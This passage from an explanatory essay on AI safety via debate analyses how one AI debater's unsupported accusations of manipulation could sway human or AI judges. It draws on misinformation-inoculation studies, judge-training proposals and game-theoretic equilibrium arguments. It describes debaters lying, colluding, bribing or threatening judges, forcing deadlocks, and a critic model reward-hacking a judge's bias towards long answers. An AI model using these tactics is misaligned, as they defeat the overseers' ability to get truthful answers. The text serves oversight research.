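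Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed five earlier studies of *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, a similar game about COVID-19. Some participants played one of these games, while control groups played *Tetris* or did nothing. The players' discrimination improved by only 0.08 standard deviations more than the control groups', a difference that could easily be chance. Their tendency to call news false increased by 0.41 standard deviations more than the control groups', which is unlikely to be chance.

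The data fit two explanations. The players may have seen as much evidence of truth in each headline as before but demanded more before calling it true, or the games may have made every headline look less true. Either would affect an honest debater in much the same way, because the judge would believe less of what she said.

Supporters of inoculation replied with a larger analysis. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) combined 33 experiments with 37,025 participants in total and found that both games and videos improved discrimination without making people more suspicious overall.

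In *Helping people spot misinformation*, Stafford was impressed by the new analysis but noted that all 33 experiments came from the same extended research group. If the experiments shared a flaw, such as false headlines that were unrealistically easy to recognise, adding more of them would not remove it. He also cited an independent study by Hoes and colleagues (2024), which found that common interventions made people more sceptical without making them better at telling true from false. Even so, the new analysis moved him back towards thinking that inoculation works.

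In December 2025, the critics Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham published *Re-examining the bad news game*, a follow-up to an Indian study of 1,002 people in which discrimination had improved by 0.45 standard deviations. Everyone in that study had rated one set of headlines before the game and another set afterwards, so the second set might have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues gave about half of their 150 Indian participants the sets in the opposite order. Average discrimination, measured as area under the curve, was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it, and suspicion did not reliably change either. Each set had only two true headlines and six false ones, and the sample was too small to detect a very small effect.

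Inoculation may therefore help, but the evidence doesn't justify assuming that it will make judges more discerning, and any gain may be narrow. In an exploratory analysis, *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* found that one inoculation made people slightly better, by 0.11 standard deviations, at judging false statements in favour of delaying climate action. It did not help them judge true statements in favour of delay, or true or false statements in favour of climate action.

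People also tend to be too suspicious before any training. In *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, Pfänder and Altay (2025) pooled 67 research articles covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries. Participants generally rated true news as more accurate than false news, but they were better at recognising false news as false than true news as true. Training that makes people more suspicious would worsen this imbalance.

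### Why suspicion favours the accuser

Suppose Bob accuses Alice of manipulation and the judge rereads her last message to decide whether he is right. With the earlier figures, an untrained judge upholds 60% of true accusations and 20% of false ones. A judge who has only become more suspicious through training upholds 80% of true accusations and 40% of false ones. If half of all accusations are true, an accusation has a 75% chance of being true when the untrained judge upholds it and a 67% chance when the suspicious judge does.

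The penalty for failed accusations would also have to rise. If an accuser gains one point when the judge upholds an accusation, the penalty must exceed 0.25 points to deter false accusations before the training and 0.67 points afterwards.

An accusation directs the judge's suspicion at one debater. If Bob accuses Alice before she has said anything about him, the judge reads her messages looking for tricks but may read his normally. Suspicion might do less harm if it fell equally on both debaters, because a judge choosing between two answers could still compare their arguments.

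The judge could instead learn to distrust accusers. This would protect Alice from Bob, but it would also make the judge less likely to believe true warnings. If a judge upholds 80% of true accusations and 40% of false ones, and training lowers those rates to 60% and 20%, the judge is no better at telling the two apart. It also now misses 40% of real manipulations instead of 20%.

No training can teach a judge to tell a true unsupported accusation from a false one when both use the same words. The judge has to look for evidence elsewhere, usually in Alice's messages, and leave the verdict unchanged if it finds none.

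### Practice with feedback

Seabrooke and colleagues suggest that *Bad News* might not improve discrimination because it gives players little practice in recognising true news, and because some of the techniques it teaches also appear in reliable sources. They cite research that found highly polarised coverage in reputable newspapers. The same difficulty arises in debate, where an honest debater will sometimes discredit an opponent who deserves it. A judge who treats that as a sign of dishonesty will rule against the honest debater.

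One proposal is to let people learn from examples with feedback. But in an experiment by Leder and colleagues with 2,558 people, players who also did feedback exercises improved their discrimination by only 0.06 standard deviations. Seabrooke and colleagues consider this negligible.

Samuel Bowman, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, described a plan for training judges of AI debates in his talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023). Judges would practise extensively on questions whose answers the developers can check, learning each time whether they had been right, before judging debates on harder and less familiar questions. This feedback corrects excessive suspicion as well as gullibility, because a judge who believes a false accusation against a debater may later learn that the debater's answer was correct. If the judge is a model, developers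 can fine-tune it on the correct verdicts, as Bowman's colleagues did with Anthropic's Claude 2.

The proportion of true accusations in the practice debates matters. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) mentions evidence that the game made people rate true items as more reliable when half the items were true, but not when most were false. If almost every accusation in the practice debates were false, a judge could score well by ignoring them all, and would then also ignore the first true warning of a mind hack. If almost all were true, the judge would learn to believe Bob's accusations.

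Feedback may not correct every weakness in judges. A member of Bowman's audience asked whether debaters at equilibrium would simply hide their mistakes in the judges' blind spots. Bowman agreed that this was a real worry, but he suspected that a careful judge would eventually stop falling for a fallacy after being fooled by it several times and having it pointed out each time. He also expected to use only a small, heavily trained group of judges. If some flaws survived the training, however, he said, "then none of this works". He knew of no good evidence on how likely that was, and he called it a big open question whether judges' skill would carry over to unfamiliar subjects.

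### Staying at 50-50

Bowman also proposed a rule for reaching verdicts. The judge gives a probability for each of two answers, and the debaters' rewards depend on these probabilities. If the judge is 75% confident in Alice's answer, Alice gets a small reward and Bob loses a small amount. The judge should move far from 50-50 only after seeing a fully satisfactory reason to believe one answer. Even if Alice has been clear and cooperative and has answered all of Bob's points, the judge should stay at 50-50 unless she has made a comprehensive case.

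The debaters have to support factual claims with evidence the judge can check, such as a scientific paper or code the judge can run. Bowman is content for many debates to end without a verdict, as long as any verdict the judge does reach is right. He expects a successful case to be close to a proof, so some debates will be very long.

Bowman's rule makes an unsupported accusation less useful. Suppose Bob persuades the judge that Alice brought up Archimedes to distract from the bubble. The judge may distrust her completely, but still has no reason to believe that the water level falls. Bob would win if the judge had to choose the more trustworthy debater, but under the rule he gets 50-50.

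If judges apply the rule strictly, it also weakens true accusations. Under the 2020 instructions, a debater lost if there was compelling evidence that it had lied, whereas under Bowman's rule the same evidence removes a reason to believe the liar's answer without supporting the other one. A debater that expects at most a 50% chance of winning therefore loses nothing if the judge catches it attempting a mind hack. Developers could add a separate penalty for proven deception, but that would again reward false accusations that the judge believes.

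### A debater who wants no verdict

A losing debater can also use the rule to escape defeat. Suppose each debater's reward is the judge's probability for its answer minus one half. If the judge is about to put 90% on Alice's answer, Bob will get −0.4. If he can bring the judge back to 50-50, he gets zero. The judge only has to doubt that Alice's reasons are fully satisfactory, not believe that she is dishonest. If an accusation brings the judge back to 50-50 one time in four and otherwise changes nothing, it raises Bob's average reward from −0.4 to −0.3.

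He is most likely to succeed if Alice's answer relies on something the judge has to take on trust, such as a measurement. Bowman's demand for checkable evidence helps because it leaves the judge with fewer claims to take on trust.

Frequent deadlocks would also weaken the training. If Bob can force a 50-50 verdict in 80% of the debates he would otherwise lose by 0.4, Alice's average reward in those debates falls from 0.4 to 0.08. She still gains by defending the right answer honestly, but much less.

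Developers could penalize both debaters for a deadlock. But any penalty below 0.4 still leaves Bob better off than losing, and Alice receives the same penalty in addition to missing out on the 0.4 she would have won. A shared penalty would also mean that the debate was no longer zero-sum. Both debaters could gain by agreeing to give the judge a persuasive reason for a verdict, true or not, which is the sort of collusion that worried Irving and colleagues.

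A better safeguard is to hold accusations to the standard that Bowman sets for answers. If Alice has given the judge a satisfactory reason, Bob's accusation changes the verdict only if he gives a satisfactory reason to doubt hers. His remark about distraction then leaves the judge at 90%. But the judge will sometimes ignore a debater who has noticed a real manipulation and can't explain it.

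## Whether false accusations defeat the equilibrium argument

Rules, formats and training can reduce what Bob gains by accusing Alice without evidence. If he still gains something, his accusation threatens the main theoretical argument for debate, that lying loses at equilibrium.

### The premise that accusations attack

The equilibrium argument has four premises:

1. Each debater cares only about winning, and one debater's gain is the other's loss.
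2. The rules treat the debaters alike, so an equilibrium strategy wins at least half the time on average, whatever the opponent does.
3. For every dishonest strategy, the honest debater has a reply that wins before this judge.
4. Training brings the debaters to an equilibrium, or close to one.

If the third premise is true, every dishonest strategy loses more than half its debates against some reply, so none can be an equilibrium strategy, which always secures an even chance of winning. Poisoning the well casts doubt on this premise. Alice may have a perfect refutation of Bob's claim about the ice cube, but it wins only if the judge still gives it weight after hearing Bob's warning, and real judges may not. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) concludes from 68 AI-written dialogues about detective mysteries that manipulative rhetoric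 sways human judges, though it did not test accusations against the opponent.

The third premise also lets Alice's winning reply depend on Bob's strategy. She might need one reply if he accuses her at the start and another if he waits. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) criticises prover-estimator debate for guaranteeing only that such a reply exists. It offers a protocol in which honesty is a dominant strategy, one that wins whatever the other side does, and argues that training for dominant strategies is much more stable in practice. But the honest debater wins under this protocol by showing the human judge a flawed subclaim, so the judge still has to rule on that subclaim and not on the character of the debater who found it.

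Brown-Cohen and colleagues count a protocol as successful only if every equilibrium leads to correct answers on almost all questions. A single equilibrium in which debaters win by making false accusations would therefore make the protocol fail. Developers could not detect such an equilibrium from the rewards, because all equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game give a player the same expected reward. Two evenly matched debaters would each win half their debates, whether they accused each other falsely or argued honestly.

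### What an accusation tells the judge

In an invented example, the judge knows only that a debater is equally likely to be honest or dishonest. Honest debaters accuse their opponents in 60% of debates, since they often have something to complain about, and dishonest debaters do so in 20%. Among 100 honest and 100 dishonest debaters, 60 honest and 20 dishonest ones will make an accusation, so an accuser is 75% likely to be honest. The remaining 40 honest and 80 dishonest debaters stay silent, so a silent debater is only 33% likely to be honest.

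These rates can't last, because a dishonest debater can raise the judge's estimate of its honesty from 33% to 75% by adding a one-sentence accusation, without penalty. If dishonest debaters start accusing in 40% of debates, an accuser is 60% likely to be honest. Once they accuse in 60%, accusers and silent debaters are both 50% likely to be honest, so the accusation carries no information. If they accused in 90%, accusers would be only 40% likely to be honest and silent debaters 80%, so dishonest debaters would gain by accusing less often. The judge's estimates give debaters a reason to change how often they accuse until honest and dishonest debaters accuse equally often.

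A judge who looks at both debaters can learn a little more at first. Suppose exactly one debater is honest and they decide independently whether to accuse. At the original accusation rates, if only one of them accuses the other, the accuser is 86% likely to be honest. But this figure also falls to 50% when honest and dishonest debaters accuse at the same rate.

Economists call messages of this sort cheap talk, because the sender loses nothing by sending them and the listener can't verify them. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) models an informed sender who advises a receiver. The further apart their interests are, the less the sender's messages can convey. In the paper's main example, the sender knows a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and wants the receiver's guess to be too high by a fixed amount. The messages can convey something about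 the number only if that amount is below a quarter.

Bare accusations can convey even less information than the messages in Crawford and Sobel's model. Their sender prefers a higher guess when the true number is higher, so some information can get through. But a debater prefers to win whether or not it is honest, so dishonest debaters will also use any wording that makes the judge favour an honest accuser.

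Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches nearly the opposite result for evidence that a sender can withhold but can't falsify. A seller whose product did well in tests will show the results. Buyers then suspect any seller who shows nothing, so sellers with middling results show theirs too, until only those with the worst results have no reason to.

Substantiated accusations are closer to Milgrom's case, because Bob can choose which of Alice's sentences to quote but can't change what she wrote. The cat-and-dog game that Irving and colleagues played informally relies on a similar inference. Each player could reveal only one pixel to the judge per debate. If Alice claimed that a pixel was green and Bob knew otherwise, he could win by revealing it. If he revealed nothing, he in effect admitted that she was telling the truth.

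The judge can draw a similar conclusion when Bob accuses Alice and quotes nothing. Suppose half of all accusations are true. Accusers with a true complaint can quote a damaging sentence 80% of the time, while false accusers can find one that looks damaging 10% of the time. An accusation is then 89% likely to be true if it comes with a quotation and 18% likely if it doesn't. But this inference assumes that a debater with a true complaint can usually support it. It would be unfair to Bob if his evidence were in Alice's activations, or if he knew that her obfuscated argument contained a mistake but couldn't locate it.

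### What happens to a good rebuttal

Suppose debaters can produce an explanation as convincing as Alice's explanation of the floating ice for 90% of right answers and only 10% of wrong ones. A judge who starts with 50% confidence in her answer should then move to 90% after reading her explanation. But Bob tells the judge that Alice is a skilled manipulator who can make any answer sound right. A judge who fully believes him expects an equally convincing explanation whether Alice is right or wrong, so the judge stays at 50% after reading it.

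An accusation does less damage if the judge only partly believes it. If the judge thinks there is a 10% chance that Alice can make wrong answers as convincing as right ones, her explanation moves the judge to 83% confidence that her answer is right. If the judge thinks the chance is 50%, her explanation moves the judge to 64%.

If Alice's chance of winning equals the judge's confidence in her answer, a fully believed accusation raises Bob's chance of winning from 10% to 50%, even though he has never defended his physics. Alice's reply would have beaten his argument about the bubble alone, but it doesn't beat that argument combined with the accusation, so the third premise is false for this judge.

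The accusation doesn't weaken steps that the judge can check without trusting Alice. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that AI judges benefited from a critic only when they treated its criticism as a claim to verify, not testimony to summarise.

### Judges who can and cannot ignore Bob

If a judge ignores bare accusations completely, Bob's strategy has the same effect as it would without them, so an honest debater who could beat it without them can still beat it. The accusations then don't weaken the third premise, and the judge loses only the true warnings that a debater can't substantiate. That loss could still be serious, because it includes warnings about any mind hack that a debater can't safely quote or explain. Cohen's 25% rule doesn't count as ignoring the accusation, because the accusation still changes who wins.

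If the judge can't ignore accusations, a debater will win more often by accusing its opponent, whichever answer it defends. Optimal play therefore includes accusations.

This applies to Alice too. Suppose she accuses Bob in return, and the judge comes to think that each of them has a 50% chance of being a skilled manipulator. Her explanation may still move the judge to 64% confidence, so that she does better by defending the right answer than the wrong one. But she also does better by accusing Bob, whether or not the accusation is true. With this judge, the debaters might give correct answers about ice while lying about each other. If the judge believes the accusations completely, defending the correct answer no longer gives a debater an advantage.

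### Biased judges, threats and bribes

The positive results in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* concern a game without accusations. In Vojtěch Kovařík and Ryan Carey's model, debaters can only reveal elementary features of the world, such as the pixels of an image, and the judge can check any one feature. They leave lies out of the analysis because an opponent could point out a lie, which the judge could then test and penalise. If the correct answer depends on no more features than each debater has turns, every equilibrium gives that answer, because either debater alone can reveal every relevant feature. If it depends on one more feature, the debate's answer can be as wrong as possible.

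Even in this game, a debater can make a move that resembles an accusation. Kovařík and Carey construct questions with an unlikely problem and an equally unlikely fix, which don't affect the judge's estimate at first. If Bob reveals the problem, the estimate drops to zero, and it recovers only when Alice spends a turn revealing the fix. In a harsher version, she needs several turns to answer one of his. The problem Bob reveals in the game is real, but a charge of manipulation can waste Alice's time in the same way even if it is false. Bob makes it in a sentence, and she may have to go back through all her messages to answer it.

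Kovařík and Carey propose modeling a biased judge by replacing the true probabilities of different worlds with the judge's mistaken ones and calculating rewards from the resulting beliefs. This could describe a judge who overestimates how many debaters are manipulators. They leave open how gradually debate becomes less reliable as judges move further from the ideal. In the example of Alice's explanation, a little unfounded suspicion lowers the judge's confidence only from 90% to 83%, so a small bias need not ruin the debate.

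Debaters might also try to bribe or threaten the judge. Kovařík and Carey point out that a promise or threat can work even if the debater can't carry it out, as long as the judge believes that it can. Bob's false warning of a mind hack also works if the judge believes it.

In one extension of the model, some of the judge's checks are dangerous because they trigger a real hack. Instead of returning information, they bypass the debate and set the debaters' rewards directly. This recreates the problem Dai raised, because Bob can call a harmless check dangerous. Kovařík and Carey suggest that a second debate could decide whether a debater is arguing fairly, but they warn that this question may be harder to judge than the original one.

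They also suggest reversing the order in which the debaters speak. If this changes the debaters' rewards a lot, the debate is probably far from promoting the truth. Suppose the judge ends at 0.2 with one order and 0.8 with the other. In their game, any answer between those figures is then optimal, so at least one optimal answer must be wrong by 0.3 or more. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports a significant bias in favour of the second debater when language models take turns.

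Irving and colleagues suggest asking for the judge's opinion after different statements, since debate isn't working if each new statement still reverses that opinion at the end. Developers could adapt this test to accusations by having Bob accuse Alice at the start of one debate and at the end of another. The judge's answers would show whether confidence in Alice falls after Bob accuses her, and whether it recovers after she replies.

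### Telling an honest equilibrium from a dishonest one

In the online essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Abram Demski asks what must be true of arguments for honesty to win. He assumes that every bad argument has a defeater, an explanation that shows the judge why the argument is bad. If the defeater is itself a bad argument, it has a defeater too.

Demski proposes scoring each turn separately. A debater gets one point for apparently defeating the previous statement, and loses two if the next statement apparently defeats what it said. It can also concede. In his example, one AI recommends spending a found $100 on a kitten. The other wins a point by objecting that the owner's next apartment might not allow pets, and the first answers that a friend would take the kitten. If both debaters are otherwise honest, one who makes a false objection gains one point and then loses two, so conceding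 is better.

He acknowledges that honesty may not be the only equilibrium. Every argument might also have a pseudo-defeater, a wrong counterargument that initially convinces the judge. A bare accusation is nearly a pseudo-defeater for everything, because "She is saying that to distract you" can follow any statement, true or false. Bob gains a point if the judge accepts the accusation, and loses two only if Alice's answer then defeats it. The accusation therefore raises his expected score whenever her chance of defeating it is below one half. Her chance may well be that low, because she can't prove her motive.

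Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that no scoring rule based on the judge's opinions can make honesty the only equilibrium in the worst case. If every honest argument has a dishonest rebuttal that convinces the judge, nothing in the game lets the debaters tell honesty from dishonesty. He suspected that the second debater would then either concede to the first, whatever the first had said, or keep arguing until the last speaker won. Honesty is the only equilibrium if chains of replies end before the debate does, because the honest debater eventually makes a statement with no convincing dishonest rebuttal.

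Demski agreed that nothing distinguishes an honest equilibrium from a dishonest one for sufficiently smart players. He argued instead that true defeaters might be easier to find than false ones during training. A debater that had settled into honesty "would have to invent the whole art of lying" in a single training step to benefit from lying. He presented this as the strongest form of his earlier position, but said spelling it out had somewhat reduced his confidence in debate.

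Accusations are a difficult case for this fallback because they take little skill. A debater may need many attempts to learn to write a false argument about buoyancy that survives questioning. But it can accuse its opponent of deceiving the judge on the first try, and it can use the same sentence in a debate about any subject.

Shah also argued that an honest first speaker always wins an unlimited debate if a finite tree of steps supports its answer and the judge can verify each step. The opponent has to dispute one of the steps or concede. Each dispute brings the debate closer to a step that the judge can check directly, where the honest speaker wins.

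Demski objected that the opponent might do neither. In his example, one player proves in small steps that 2 + 2 is 4. The other replies that it must be 5, because 2 + 3 is 6 and 2 is one less than 3. It admits it doesn't know which of the first player's steps is wrong, and invites the first player to find the mistake in its own argument instead. Shah's proof therefore needs a rule that makes each side answer the other's steps, and he said he preferred formats with such a rule. The rule would also stop Bob from avoiding Alice's steps by talking about her motives, because he would have to say which step he disputes.

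### Before the debaters have earned trust

Even if the only equilibrium is honest, the debaters still have to reach it. Early in training both may be lying, so a judge who assumes one of them is honest will often be mistaken. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski objects to making judges pretend answers are honest when they usually aren't. He also argues that a judge's distrust can keep debaters from ever becoming honest.

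The prime-counting debate shows how this could happen. The judge accepts most of Alice's counts only by assuming that Bob would have challenged a false one. A judge who expects false counts to go unchallenged learns almost nothing about the total from testing a single number. Alice then gains little by dividing the range honestly, and Bob gains little by finding the half with the mistake. As a result, neither learns to do their part, and the judge is right to keep distrusting them.

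Demski suggests starting with questions where one reply can expose a wrong answer, for example by pointing out the single incorrect distance in a proposed route. Once debaters are reliable on these questions, the developers can freeze the debaters and use them to help the judge with harder ones. One commenter thought a judge who couldn't trust unchallenged claims would get bad answers from most debates.

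Bob's accusations can bring back this distrust after the debaters have earned the judge's trust. If he persuades the judge that Alice's unchallenged counts are probably false, she loses the benefit of all of them, even though he hasn't shown that any particular count is wrong.

A debater who makes false accusations may not have to destroy the judge's trust in his opponent completely. *The Confidence Game* (2026) models a user who decides whether to give a task to a single AI after hearing how confident it is. When trust is below a threshold, the user does not delegate in any equilibrium, whatever the AI reports. Above the threshold, there is an equilibrium in which the user delegates after a report of high confidence. But the AI is not honest in the last round, because it can claim high confidence in a task it expects to fail and rely on the user to take the failure for an honest mistake.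 If judges of debates have a similar threshold, a small loss of trust could have a large effect on a debater who was just above it.

Debaters that are close to an honest equilibrium can also start making accusations. Irving and colleagues note that play near the equilibrium depends critically on the judge, especially on how much the judge values better arguments compared with pointing out flaws. A judge who mostly rewards finding flaws gives a nearly honest debater a reason to allege flaws it hasn't found.

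Judges may also react too slowly to changes in how often accusers are honest. In the invented example, suppose the judge learned early on that 75% of accusers were honest and never revised this figure. Dishonest debaters would begin to accuse in every debate. If honest debaters still accused in 60% of debates, only 37.5% of accusers would be honest. The dishonest debaters would have no reason to stop, because the judge would still believe accusers as much as before. The balance in the example depends on the judge keeping this figure up to date.

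Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to write and criticise solutions to mathematics problems for a weaker, fixed AI judge. In preliminary runs, the critic's messages grew much longer, and it soon won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's bias towards long answers. Limiting critiques to 150 words stopped this, and the judge then stayed accurate for longer than it did without a critic. Favouring long answers is a different weakness from believing accusations, but the preliminary runs show how quickly a critic can learn to exploit a weakness when doing so takes little skill.

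A judge could ignore bare accusations from the start of training. Many would be true then, since both debaters often lie. But if Alice and Bob are both lying, Bob's accusation that Alice is lying gives the judge no reason to prefer him, so the judge would lose little by ignoring it.
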